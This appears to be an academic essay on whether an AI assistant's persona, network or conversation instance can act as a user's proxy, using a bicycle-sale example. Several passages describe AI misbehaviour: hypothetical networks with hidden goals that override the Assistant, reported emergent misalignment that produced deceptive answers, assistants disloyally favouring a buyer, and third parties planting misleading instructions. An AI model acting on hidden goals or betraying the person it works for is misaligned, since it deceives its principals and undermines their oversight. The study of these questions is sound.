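# Whether the assistant persona or the underlying network is the proxy that acts for a user

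## Principals, proxies, networks and assistant characters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text and then adapt for conversation. People increasingly use them to deal with other people. Meta (2026) added a feature to Facebook Marketplace that drafts and sends replies to buyers, using the price, availability and pickup location in the seller's listing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained over real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed 186 deals. The employees could not step in once trading began.

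When people say that "the assistant" acts for a user in such cases, they could mean a trained network, a character that the network produces, or a single running conversation. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these could be an agent, and so about which, if any, could be somebody's representative.

In a small example, Ana asks an AI assistant to sell her bicycle for at least 200 euros. Ben, who wants to buy it, joins the conversation, offers 170 and asks for the lowest price the seller would accept. The assistant replies that the bicycle is in good condition and costs 220. Ana's instruction clearly shaped that reply, but it is much less clear whether anyone has acted for her.

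Ana is the *principal* here, the person on whose behalf the bicycle is sold. A *proxy* is an agent whom the principal has authorized, and whose act in that role counts as the principal doing something. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives the example of a house sale under power of attorney, in which the owner sells the house even though the proxy signs the documents. Similarly, if Ana had sent her brother to meet Ben and take the money, she would still have been the one who sold the bicycle. Ludwig contrasts this with a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's assets. The guardian acts for the child, but the child has not authorized anyone, and we do not say that the child bought or sold anything. Besides being authorized, a proxy must accept the role and act with the right intention.

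### Two senses of "represent"

Much of the confusion comes from the verb "represent", which can mean acting for someone or portraying someone as something. A lawyer represents her client before the court, and in her closing statement she may also represent the client as an innocent bystander. Fossen uses these examples in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* to separate the two senses, and notes that German has different words for them, *vertreten* and *darstellen*. Acting for someone relates two parties, the lawyer and the client, while a portrayal has a third term, the way it presents the client. Fossen finds that political theorists who blur the two senses make ambiguous claims about what representatives do.

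Neuroscientists and computer scientists use "representation" in a related sense, for an internal state that carries information about something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a very permissive usage, on which any state that depends statistically on a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Other researchers reserve the word for information that is relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use, or for information that the system does use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, which require that the system use the information and that the state could in principle be wrong.

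None of these requirements, even the strictest, involves a principal or an authorization. It therefore helps to distinguish *acting for* someone, which means being their representative, from *tracking* them, which means carrying information about them. A burglar who has watched a house for a month tracks its owners very well but does not act for them.

The slide from one to the other is easy to make even in careful technical work. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, train language models to stand in for absent people in group discussions. They start from acting for: representation makes an absent person's preferences present through a proxy agent. Their formal definition then measures something else. Let π* be the way the real participants would behave, π̃ the behaviour of a group in which models replace some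 or all of them, and τ a procedure that turns what everyone says into an outcome ω. Let Q assign each participant a payoff from each outcome. The measure is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ ),

where E stands for the expected value and L for the size of the discrepancy. A perfect stand-in scores zero: across all the procedures and payoffs considered, people can expect to fare just as they would have fared by taking part themselves.

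Suppose Ana, bargaining over the bicycle in person, would have given in and sold it for 180. By that definition, a model that also gives in at 180 reproduces her perfectly, even though it breaks her instruction, and a model that holds out for 200 scores worse. A stranger could also build a perfect stand-in from Ana's old messages without telling her. The definition suits one of Jarrett and colleagues' purposes, which is to simulate group decisions and improve the procedure before real people use it, but it leaves out what makes someone a proxy. *Habermolt* (2026), which also concerns AI agents in group deliberation, adds that people should write their own input and be able to inspect and correct what an agent has said on their behalf. That comes closer to describing a proxy, since a person who can correct the agent has some control over what it says in her name.

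In Project Deal, after an interview of less than ten minutes, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarked on how accurately the agent had modeled his preferences. The agent tracked his preferences well but shopped for him badly, because he had no use for a second snowboard.

Research on the insides of networks can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a network is selling Ana's bicycle, and someone can read her minimum of 200 euros off its internal state. This would show that the network tracks a fact about Ana, but not that it represents her. A network bargaining for Ben might well contain that fact too, because knowing the seller's lowest price is very useful to a buyer.

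### The user and the principal

The person typing is not always the principal. On Facebook Marketplace, the buyer types the message, but the automatic reply serves the seller, who may be asleep. In the bicycle sale, Ana and Ben both type, but the assistant is supposed to work for only one of them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users of those products. The term is wider here than in the philosophy of action, where Anthropic would not count as a principal when an assistant sells Ana's bicycle for her. But the wider use includes operators, whose interests may differ from the user's. If Ana reaches her assistant through a second-hand sales platform, the platform is an operator with its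 own instructions, and it may care more about a quick sale than about her price.

Ben takes part in the conversation but is not a principal. Anthropic's examples of such parties include the other person in a conversation when Claude is translating for someone, and an AI agent negotiating on somebody else's behalf. Claude should treat instructions in documents or search results as information rather than commands. It should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests". Claude should therefore tell Ben the truth about the brakes, but it does not owe him a discount. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise lets both users and developers override many of the assistant's defaults, and warns that a third party may mislead the assistant, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website. Ben could try to mislead it in a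 similar way by writing that the seller has already agreed to 150.

A network may contain a *user model*, meaning whatever inside it carries information about the user's traits, beliefs or aims, such as Ana's age. *Principal-tracking* is more demanding, because the network must carry information about whom the assistant is acting for and use it. Suppose the assistant worked for Ben instead, with every fact about the two people unchanged, including her age and minimum and his budget and eagerness. The assistant should now push the price down. A network could represent both people in perfect detail and still lack the information about which of them the assistant is acting for.

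### How the reply to Ben comes about

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In *pre-training*, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, until it is good at predicting how books, articles, code and forum threads continue.

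To predict that material well, a network has to model people to some extent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows. A *persona* here is a stable character of this sort that a network can produce, with its own apparent beliefs, values and traits.

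In *post-training*, developers turn the predictor into a product by feeding the network dialogues between a user and a character labelled "Assistant" and adjusting the weights so that the Assistant's answers become more helpful and accurate. In the finished product, a conversation still reaches the network as one long text divided into user and Assistant turns, and the network continues the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the Assistant, a character in the dialogue, from the network that generates its lines and from the whole system that a company sells.

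Ana's request, Ben's offer and the Assistant's earlier replies are all part of that one text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the network processes every token in the same way, with the same weights, whether a person typed it or the network generated it. Turn labels help to tell the speakers apart, but if the platform puts Ben's messages into the user's turns, he gets the same label as Ana.

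As the network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *activations*. Each layer takes the list from the previous layer and adds two contributions to it, one from its attention component and one from a component called an MLP. A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to *directions* in that space. The further the point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and find good support for this picture for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others.

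The MLP handles each token position separately, while *attention* carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Each of many attention heads computes a *key* and a *value* for every token. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content filed under it. At a later token, the head computes a *query*, compares it with the earlier keys, and mixes in the corresponding values, giving more weight to closer matches. When the Assistant's reply reaches the words "the price is", a query can match the key at Ana's "200", many turns back, so that her minimum influences the next word.

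Software stores the keys and values in the *KV cache* so that the network doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier positions feeding the prediction at the 101st token (8 heads in each of 80 layers, over 100 earlier positions). Each conversation has its own cache, even when thousands of conversations run on the same weights. If a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds the cache by running the transcript through the network again, which gives nearly identical contents. If a different model takes over halfway, it can't use the old cache and has to compute a new one with its own weights.

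To find out what information activations carry, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that takes activations as its input. They might collect activations from thousands of conversations, label each with the user's age group, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can carry highly relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour. A probe may therefore recover Ana's age from information that has no effect on the answer to Ben.

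Researchers use *steering* to test for such an effect. In a common version, they average the activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not, which gives a direction v. They then replace h with h + αv while the network runs, where α sets the strength of the push, and observe the output. Such experiments have made models both more and less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues take a consistent change in output as evidence that the direction has a causal influence, but caution that the push may disturb several features at once and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

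For the bicycle sale, researchers could look for a direction in the network's activations that separates working for the seller from working for the buyer, then steer along it to see whether the Assistant starts bargaining for Ben. A clean result would be good evidence that the system tracks which principal it is working for, but it would not make anything in the system Ana's proxy.

### Who might be acting for Ana

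One candidate is the *Assistant*, the default helpful persona that post-training strengthens and that users normally meet. Another is the *network*, the architecture and weights, regardless of which character it is producing. A third is the *virtual instance*, the network as it runs through this one conversation, regardless of which hardware does the computing. There may also be no representative at all, in which case Ana sold the bicycle herself, using a complex tool. This last view gets some support from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who, as Beckmann and Butlin report, regards the lasting partner in such conversations as an illusion.

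## What a proxy must be and what it must intend

Whether Ana has a representative or only a complex tool depends on what a representative must be. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for people and organizations, because a company or a country can only speak, sign or sell through somebody. Much of the recent discussion starts from Ludwig's account, set out in a 2014 paper and then in *Proxy Agency*. He builds it from the case of a spokesperson.

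### How one person's words become another's announcement

In March 2017 Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, delivered a prepared statement denying that Obama's White House had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Obama, not Lewis, made the denial. Ludwig uses this example in *Proxy Assertion* and explains it with ideas that also apply to chess.

Ludwig holds that anything a proxy does as a proxy can only be done intentionally, and chess is the same. People can break a vase by accident, but they can't play chess or look for their keys unintentionally. A game of chess is a pattern of moves that the players produce by intentionally following the rules. Two people who had never heard of chess might happen to move the pieces in the pattern of a legal game, but they would not be playing chess. Philosophers call rules like those of chess *constitutive*, because following them intentionally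 is part of the activity. Rules of order for meetings are not constitutive, since people can hold a meeting without them.

The rules of chess define how a rook moves but not which object is the rook. The players have to settle on the same object, and a bottle cap will do. A *status function* is a function that a thing can perform only because the people involved accept that it has that function. A 20-dollar bill works as money only if people treat it as money, whereas a gun fires whatever anyone thinks of it. A *status role* is a status function that people give to an agent, who must exercise her own agency to fulfil it, as judges and senators do. Captors also assign a role to a prisoner of war, but they enforce it with threats and do not expect him to agree to it. Ludwig sets such imposed roles aside. A spokesperson accepts her role, so "status role" here means only roles that the holder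 accepts.

For Lewis to speak for Obama, Obama has to authorize him, and the journalists have to understand what a spokesperson is for and know that Lewis is Obama's. When Lewis then delivers a denial in that role, it counts as Obama's, because everyone concerned has accepted this way of making one. Obama has the same commitments as if he had spoken in person, and the journalists can hold him to account if the statement is false. A stranger who read out the same sentence would not commit Obama to anything, and neither would Lewis if he repeated it to a friend over dinner, because he would then be speaking for himself.

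Obama also contributes to the denial by authorizing Lewis. His authorization helps cause the denial and is part of what makes Lewis's utterance a denial by Obama, much as following the rules is part of what makes a series of moves a game of chess. As Ludwig puts it, the spokesperson merely takes the last step. We sometimes distinguish the two roles in ordinary language. For example, an attorney and her client both file bankruptcy papers, but only the client files for bankruptcy.

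### Discretion, sub-agents and guardians

Lewis had a fixed text, so he was little more than a mouthpiece. Most proxies have to make choices, and the more freedom a proxy has, the more of the intending the proxy has to do. In one of Ludwig's examples, an investor gives someone a power of attorney to trade shares as she judges best. He has bought whatever she buys in his name, but he did not intentionally buy the particular shares, and he may never have heard of the companies. He intentionally managed his investments through her, while the intention to buy a given share on a given day was hers alone.

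A proxy may also have the power to appoint further proxies. Voters authorize a legislature, which authorizes committees, and a company authorizes a manager, who hires people to represent the company. The principals at the start of such a chain may know nothing about what happens at the end, but on Ludwig's account they are still among the agents of the result, because each later authorization depends on theirs.

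A court-appointed guardian meets nearly all of these conditions. She acts in the child's name and has an official role that banks and buyers recognize. But she is not a proxy, because the child has neither authorized her nor accepted the arrangement that appointed her. Accepting such an arrangement can be enough, according to Ludwig. The staff of the US Office of Management and Budget do not choose their director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, but they authorize the director indirectly by accepting that arrangement when they take their jobs.

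Other philosophers set different conditions for representing someone. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, count parents as representatives of their young children because the parents exercise claims and powers that belong primarily to the child. Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, distinguishes two grades of being spoken for. If a third party such as the state authorizes someone to sign a contract for you, the contract binds you, but you are what she calls a "minor speaker" and may reasonably look for loopholes. If you gave the authority yourself, you are a "major speaker", and looking for loopholes would conflict with your own decision.

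Paterson also allows the principal to consent afterwards. If a friend who knows your tastes orders for you while you are away from the table at a restaurant, you can treat the order as your own when you return, or refuse it as presumptuous. This loosens the requirement that authorization come first, although a stranger can hardly rely on an agreement that the principal might not adopt.

The guardian case is useful mainly because it implies that examining an agent alone is not enough to show that it is a proxy. A conscientious guardian knows whose money she is managing, has accepted the task, and makes every decision with that child in mind. Her thoughts could match a proxy's in every other respect, but she is not the child's proxy because the child has not authorized her to act.

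### Authorization and execution

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig and divides every proxy action into two events, an authorization in which the principal hands over a power to act and an execution in which the proxy uses it. Each event is an intentional act by a different agent, so the sale of a house through an estate agent consists of the owner's instruction and the agent's transaction.

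Garcia-Godinez uses this structure against David Copp, whose 1979 paper introduced the term "secondary actions" for actions attributed to one agent because of what another person did. On Garcia-Godinez's reading, Copp holds that the proxy's action constitutes the principal's. Garcia-Godinez replies that it constitutes only the execution, which is one part of the principal's action, and that Copp has left out the authorization. The reply seems right, and it helps distinguish a guardian from a holder of a power of attorney. The two may sign identical papers, but their sales differ in what the owner did beforehand. The dispute makes little difference to what the proxy must do, because on both views someone other than the principal has to perform an action.

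The principal gives the proxy a *proxy power*. Garcia-Godinez draws on legal scholarship, including Leow's *Understanding Agency* (2019), which treats agency as a relationship in which the agent can use one or more of the principal's powers. So nobody can authorize a proxy to do what they could not do themselves. If I do not own a house, for example, I cannot authorize an estate agent to sell it.

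The limits of a proxy's power also determine who is the author of what the proxy does. If a spokesperson stays within them, the company is the author of her announcement and must compensate anyone it harms. If she ignores her instructions, she is the author and owes the company for the damage, though the company may share the liability if it supervised her badly. But a proxy can be to blame even when it follows instructions. If an owner and an estate agent sell a house that both know is defective, both are to blame, even if the agent did exactly as the owner asked.

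Garcia-Godinez insists that proxies are not instruments. I can show you where I live by means of a map, but I sell my house *through* an estate agent, who makes her own decisions. A dog's owner may have to pay for what the dog destroys but cannot authorize it to do anything, so the dog is never a proxy. He also holds that an agent has a status role only if the agent accepts it.

Some representatives may not meet this last requirement. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, argues that people often come to speak for a group over their own protests, or without knowing it. A resident whom reporters keep treating as the voice of her neighbourhood might be one of them. Salkin's cases make it plausible that someone can be a representative without accepting the role, but they do not show that someone could be a proxy for a sale that way. Such people are not formally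 elected or selected, and the neighbourhood has given this resident no power to sign or sell anything.

### What the proxy intends

On Ludwig's account, a proxy intends to do her part in a transaction that she and others carry out under shared rules. Lewis intends to deliver the statement as Obama's spokesperson, so that it counts as Obama's denial.

Garcia-Godinez puts more weight on the proxy's reason. The principal and the proxy both intend the authorized action, but usually for different reasons. A homeowner sells because she needs the money or is moving abroad. For Garcia-Godinez, the estate agent sells to conform to the power the owner gave her, as she became obliged to do when she accepted the role. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an action is intentional only under a description that connects it with the reasons of the person acting. When the estate agent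 hands over the keys, she is also moving her arm and making a buyer happy, but she acts as a proxy under the description "doing what the owner authorized me to do".

An estate agent may want the commission above all and still act for her client, as long as the authorization determines which house she sells and on what terms. Her "reason" is therefore best understood as whatever settles what she does in the role. Edlich and Vandieken distinguish benefiting someone from acting for her sake. Chris benefits Sally when he picks up her pencil, but he does it because he is about to ask her for a favour. Acting on someone's behalf is different again, because it depends on where the agent's standing to act comes from and requires neither kindness nor a good result. Garcia-Godinez similarly denies that proxies must pursue the principal's best interests, although at least one legal textbook he cites,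 Munday's *Agency*, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one of special trust and loyalty.

A *proxy intention* is an intention to produce a certain result because someone else has authorized it. Two people may both intend that a house be sold for 300,000 euros, one because the owner authorized the sale and the other because he wants new neighbours. They could do and say the same things, but if the owner called to cancel, only the first would lose her reason to continue.

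It is less clear how much a proxy must know about the principal. Neither Ludwig nor Garcia-Godinez sets a minimum, but both accounts seem to require that the proxy think of someone as the principal. A spokesperson is a spokesperson for somebody, and no one can intentionally conform to a power without thinking it comes from somewhere. That thought can include very little detail. Ludwig allows that new members of an organization accept its structure without knowing the details, as people accept contracts without reading the fine print. By the same reasoning, a bidder at an auction could be a proxy for "client 14" without learning the client's name, provided she could tell that client's instructions from everyone else's.

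Paterson gives the proxy's intention a larger role. Her main example is a union negotiator who has guidelines but decides for herself when to make or accept an offer. When the negotiator accepts a deal, someone must intend to communicate acceptance. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Paterson takes this to be an intention to affect the hearer by getting the hearer to recognize that very intention. She argues that the negotiator has this intention but the union is the speaker, because the union has taken responsibility in advance for what its negotiator agrees to. Many theorists assume instead that whoever has the intention is the speaker.

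A defender of the usual view could reply that the negotiator's intention counts as the union's. Paterson answers that the negotiator sometimes speaks for herself too, so we would first have to know which of her statements are the union's, and the intention was supposed to settle that.

Another defence is that the union already intended to accept if the other side met its demands. But having a plan is different from carrying it out. Someone who plans to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast may still leave it at home. The negotiator also doesn't communicate the plan when she accepts. If her instructions are to take any deal that meets one essential demand, she would be foolish to let the other side know. Paterson's argument is convincing for negotiators but weaker for a spokesperson with a prepared text, whose principal may well have intended every word.

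Paterson also suggests how a proxy's intention involves the principal. Some members of a stranded tour group write "We need help" in the sand while the rest look for food. The writers intend any rescuers to conclude that the whole group believes it is in danger, so their intention is partly about the people they speak for. Someone who copied the same letters to pass the time would leave identical marks without that intention.

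In a later paper Paterson requires more. According to Altner and Rachar's (2024) *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, she holds that a principal is responsible just as if she had acted herself when she has authorized the proxy and the proxy acts in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective. A proxy who had to ensure such coherence would need some understanding of the principal's outlook as well as the terms of the instruction. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez do not require this.

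### Five conditions

Authorization is up to the principal, and recognition is up to the people the proxy deals with. The remaining requirements concern the proxy itself, and they come down to five:

1. Agency: it can act intentionally, for reasons.
2. Acceptance: it has taken on the role.
3. Grasp: it has some conception of who the principal is and what that person has authorized, at least enough to keep that person's instructions apart from other people's.
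4. Guidance: this grasp shapes what it does, so that a different principal or a different instruction would lead it to act differently.
5. Persistence: whoever accepted the role goes on holding it, with the commitment intact, until the task is done, the principal calls it off or someone else properly takes over.

Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez agree that a proxy must be an agent and must accept the role. Salkin's cases of unwilling representatives cast doubt on the acceptance requirement only for a looser kind of representation. The dispute over grasp is about how much a proxy must grasp, and Paterson's coherence requirement is one of the more demanding answers. The guidance requirement follows most directly from Garcia-Godinez's view of the proxy's reason, since a reason that made no difference to what someone did would hardly be her reason for doing it.

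Persistence is the least established of the five, because none of these philosophers lists it. It is an inference from the gap between accepting a task and carrying it out. If someone accepts a task on Monday and a sale takes place on Friday, something has to connect the seller on Friday with the acceptance on Monday. Otherwise nobody authorized the seller. Persistence does not require constant attention, so a proxy can sleep. Ludwig observes that a thing keeps its status function while nobody is using it, because people remain disposed to treat it in the right way. A commitment can presumably last in a similar way.

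A mere mouthpiece could fall short on grasp and guidance. Paterson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the *animator*, who produces the words, the *author*, who composes them, and the *principal*, whose statement it is. A spokesperson who reads aloud a text in a language she does not understand is only an animator. She knows whom she is speaking for but not what she is saying, and she decides only whether to read it. She would still fit Ludwig's simplest case, because she is an agent who has accepted a role. The two conditions therefore become more demanding as the proxy's discretion grows. A loudspeaker also produces the words, but it has no agency, so the other questions do not arise.

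### Ana's brother sells the bicycle

Ana asks her brother to sell her bicycle for at least 200 euros, and he agrees. On Friday he meets Ben, turns down an offer of 170 and settles on 205. Ana has sold her bicycle for 205 euros. She sold it intentionally, but she did not specifically intend to sell it for 205, since only her brother chose that figure. He meets all five conditions without being unusually devoted to his sister. He may be doing it for a share of the money, or because he wants the bicycle out of the hallway.

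His grasp of the principal would matter more if he were selling two bicycles that afternoon, Ana's for at least 200 and a neighbour's for at least 150, because he would have to remember which minimum was whose. If he mixes them up and sells Ana's for 160, he knows both minimums but has matched them to the wrong owners. He fails in a subtler way if he has privately promised Ben a bargain. He then has the necessary grasp, since he knows whose bicycle it is and what she will accept, but he fails on guidance because he uses that knowledge for the buyer.

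To test his intention, suppose Ana calls on Friday morning to say she has changed her mind. If he cancels the meeting, he was acting on her authorization, however glad he would have been to see the bicycle go. If he sells it anyway, he was acting to clear the hallway, which an observer could not have known from watching a sale that Ana never interrupted.

A good proxy intention does not guarantee a valid proxy action. Ana might message her brother to raise her minimum to 230, and he might agree to 205 before reading it. Garcia-Godinez discusses a similar case, in which a company forbids its spokesperson to disclose prices and she discloses them without knowing of the change. The company can argue that she acted outside her authority. Ana could argue the same about her brother, even though he was trying to do what she had asked.

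Other people can help Ana without being her proxy. A neighbour who overhears the offer of 170 and tells Ben to pay a fair price is speaking up for her, which Edlich and Vandieken call normative support, but he cannot agree to a price. If her brother falls ill and sends a friend to meet Ben, the friend can sell the bicycle as Ana's proxy only if her brother was free to pass the task on. The friend must also accept the task himself and learn whose bicycle it is and what she wants for it. If he finds only a note reading "205, cash" and hands over the bicycle without knowing or caring who wrote it, he has not acted with a proxy intention, even if Ben pays the same price.

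## The candidates: the character, the network, the single conversation, or none

When Ana's brother sells her bicycle, he is clearly the one acting for her, because the same man accepts the task, remembers her minimum and turns down Ben's offer of 170. With an AI assistant, it is harder to identify what is acting for the user, because one network can produce many characters and run in thousands of conversations at the same time.

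Some researchers ask where an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from, and whether any of it comes from goals in the network that the character doesn't share. Others ask which entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to "the assistant". Ana needs answers to both questions, since a proxy must be an agent and must still hold the role when the sale takes place.

### Simulators and role-play

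Beckmann and Butlin trace the distinction between network and character to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who proposed it in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. On this view, a pre-trained network is a *simulator*, and the characters in its text are *simulacra*. The network might continue one opening as a knowledgeable physician and another as a Shakespearean villain. A simulator need not share the aims of the characters it simulates. In a simulated dialogue between a seller and a buyer, the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, but the network has no preference between them.

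Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds offered a related way of talking in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). People naturally say that chatbots "know" and "think", which is useful but suggests human characteristics that the networks lack. If we treat a chatbot as playing a part, we can keep using these words for the part. "The Assistant knows that Ana wants 200 euros" is then like "Hamlet knows that Claudius killed his father", which is true in the play but doesn't imply that Hamlet was a real person. The drawback of the comparison is that it suggests an actor behind the part with wishes of his own, and the simulator view has no such actor.

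Beckmann and Butlin note that these ideas could be taken to mean that the system contains no individual, because the network is too unlike an agent and the characters are too short-lived. Ana would then have no representative, because a fictional salesman can't sell a real bicycle. But the Assistant's replies depend on what Ben writes and can end in a real sale, whereas Hamlet can't respond to his audience. Calling the Assistant a character therefore doesn't settle whether it could act for Ana.

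### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build on both ideas in their *persona selection model*. They hold that a network still simulates characters after post-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

The model also yields predictions about training. Suppose developers train a network to give the answer y to the input x. We should then ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like updating probabilities on evidence:

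new weight of character c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c),

where P(y | x, c) is the probability that c would answer x with y. Characters who were likely to give the answer gain weight, and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained networks contain a few internal features that their pre-trained versions lack.

The best-known support comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour broadly. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to half of the evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who slips security holes into someone else's code is more likely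 than most to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad effect disappears, because a helpful assistant would also write it. By the same logic, a platform that trained its Assistant to leak sellers' minimums to buyers might make it disloyal in other ways.

A network can also portray a character badly. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right figure. The number could also have nothing to do with the character, if the author is using the digits in the book to send coded messages. Only the coded message would count against the persona selection model. If the Assistant told Ben that the bicycle cost 150, there would be three similar explanations. The network may be portraying a careless salesman, it may have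 confused two numbers, or the figure may serve some purpose that isn't the Assistant's.

### Where else the goals could come from

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether any such purposes exist. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred result. They describe the possible sources of agency with images, which translate into literal claims as follows:

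- *Masked shoggoth*, after an alien creature that wears a friendly mask. The network has goals of its own, which belong to no character, and it produces the Assistant's behaviour as a means to them. It can override the Assistant and might in extreme cases stop producing it.
- *Operating system*. The network computes what its characters would do and has no goals. Post-training may add something like a filter against sexual content, but that doesn't amount to a goal.
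- *Router*. A simple mechanism selects which character speaks, and its selections promote a result that none of the characters need be aiming at.
- *Actor*. The network produces a further human-like character, who pretends to be the Assistant. A faithful actor keeps his own aims out of the performance, and an unfaithful one lets them in.
- *Author*. The network models a whole story, or the person writing it, and the direction of the story affects what the Assistant does without the Assistant intending it.

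Suppose the Assistant sells Ana's bicycle to Ben for a low price of 170. On the operating-system view, either the Assistant was disloyal or the network portrayed a loyal Assistant badly. On the shoggoth view, the low price may have served a goal of the network that neither Ana nor the Assistant knew about. A router might have switched to a more agreeable character because Ben was about to leave. An unfaithful actor might have pretended to help Ana while preferring Ben. On the author view, the conversation may have begun to read like a story in which the seller gets cheated.

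Marks and colleagues illustrate the router, the least familiar of these candidates, with a network that developers train to keep users engaged. The network might learn to try out different characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character cares about engagement. The router would be much simpler than the characters it selects, and it might well fail in situations unlike its training. It also couldn't speak for itself, since every line would still come from some character.

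Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most agency comes from characters. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the network already has. It also consists almost entirely of dialogues that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have produced, so the network can easily do well by adapting its existing ability to model people. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. However, networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without imitating human games. Goals without characters are therefore possible, and longer post-training gives them more opportunity to develop.

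There is little direct evidence. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued them as if they came from the middle of a computer file. They take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, because the network showed no sign of pursuing goals when it was outside a conversation. This evidence is fairly weak, since a network whose goals concerned its users would have little to pursue in a computer file.

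### Which entity has the beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), starts from the user's side of the conversation. He says a system has *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* if we can make sense of its behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin report that he looks for a single system that does the processing itself and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match those our theory attributes to it.

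The network does poorly by these standards. An architecture with a set of weights is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much to fit one set of beliefs. While it is selling for Ana, it may be haggling for buyers in a hundred other conversations. No particular computer fits either, because one server handles many conversations at once, and successive messages in a single conversation may go to New York, Texas and California.

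The virtual instance avoids these problems because it follows the conversation from server to server. Chalmers prefers a *thread*, which is a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation in turn. The two differ when a service switches models partway through a conversation. If Ana's platform moves to a slower reasoning model once Ben makes an offer, the first virtual instance ends but the thread continues.

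The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the question of physical location reasonably interesting but a dead end. That may be true for many purposes. But if a virtual instance accepted Ana's task, changing the model raises the same problem as her brother falling ill and sending a friend, who would have to accept the task himself.

Goldstein and Lederman, in a 2025 manuscript that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, also attribute beliefs and desires to instances. They are *interpretationists*, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On their account, post-training makes an instance want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the prompt gives it further goals. The instance in Ana's conversation therefore wants at least 200 euros for a bicycle, as she asked.

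This looks promising for a proxy, since the goal comes from the principal's own instruction. But a good prediction of behaviour may not reveal the reason for it. The description "wants 200 euros for the bicycle" fits an instance that is carrying out Ana's authorization just as well as one that has merely picked up a target from the text. Beckmann and Butlin object instead that some long conversations gradually lead a model to claim that it is conscious, although nobody has told it to. Chalmers calls the character that emerges "Aura", and neither the trained values nor the goals in the prompt would lead us to expect it.

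### Does anything last through a conversation?

In a 2025 argument reported by Beckmann and Butlin, Birch rejects all these candidates. He notes that philosophers often hold that a person persists because memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. A language model produces each token in a separate *forward pass*, one run of the computation through all the layers. Birch finds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next, and he thinks this is too little to make a lasting subject. He is asking what could be conscious, and he finds only single forward passes and physical implementations plausible. His argument would still be a problem for Ana, because a forward pass produces only one token, which is hardly enough to keep a promise.

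Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also connects the passes. In their main example, from research by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude continued a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and attention carried it forward, where it influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin liken this to an intention, because the feature came before the action, guided it and brought about what it represented. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would have the words but not the plan, and might finish the line with "habit".

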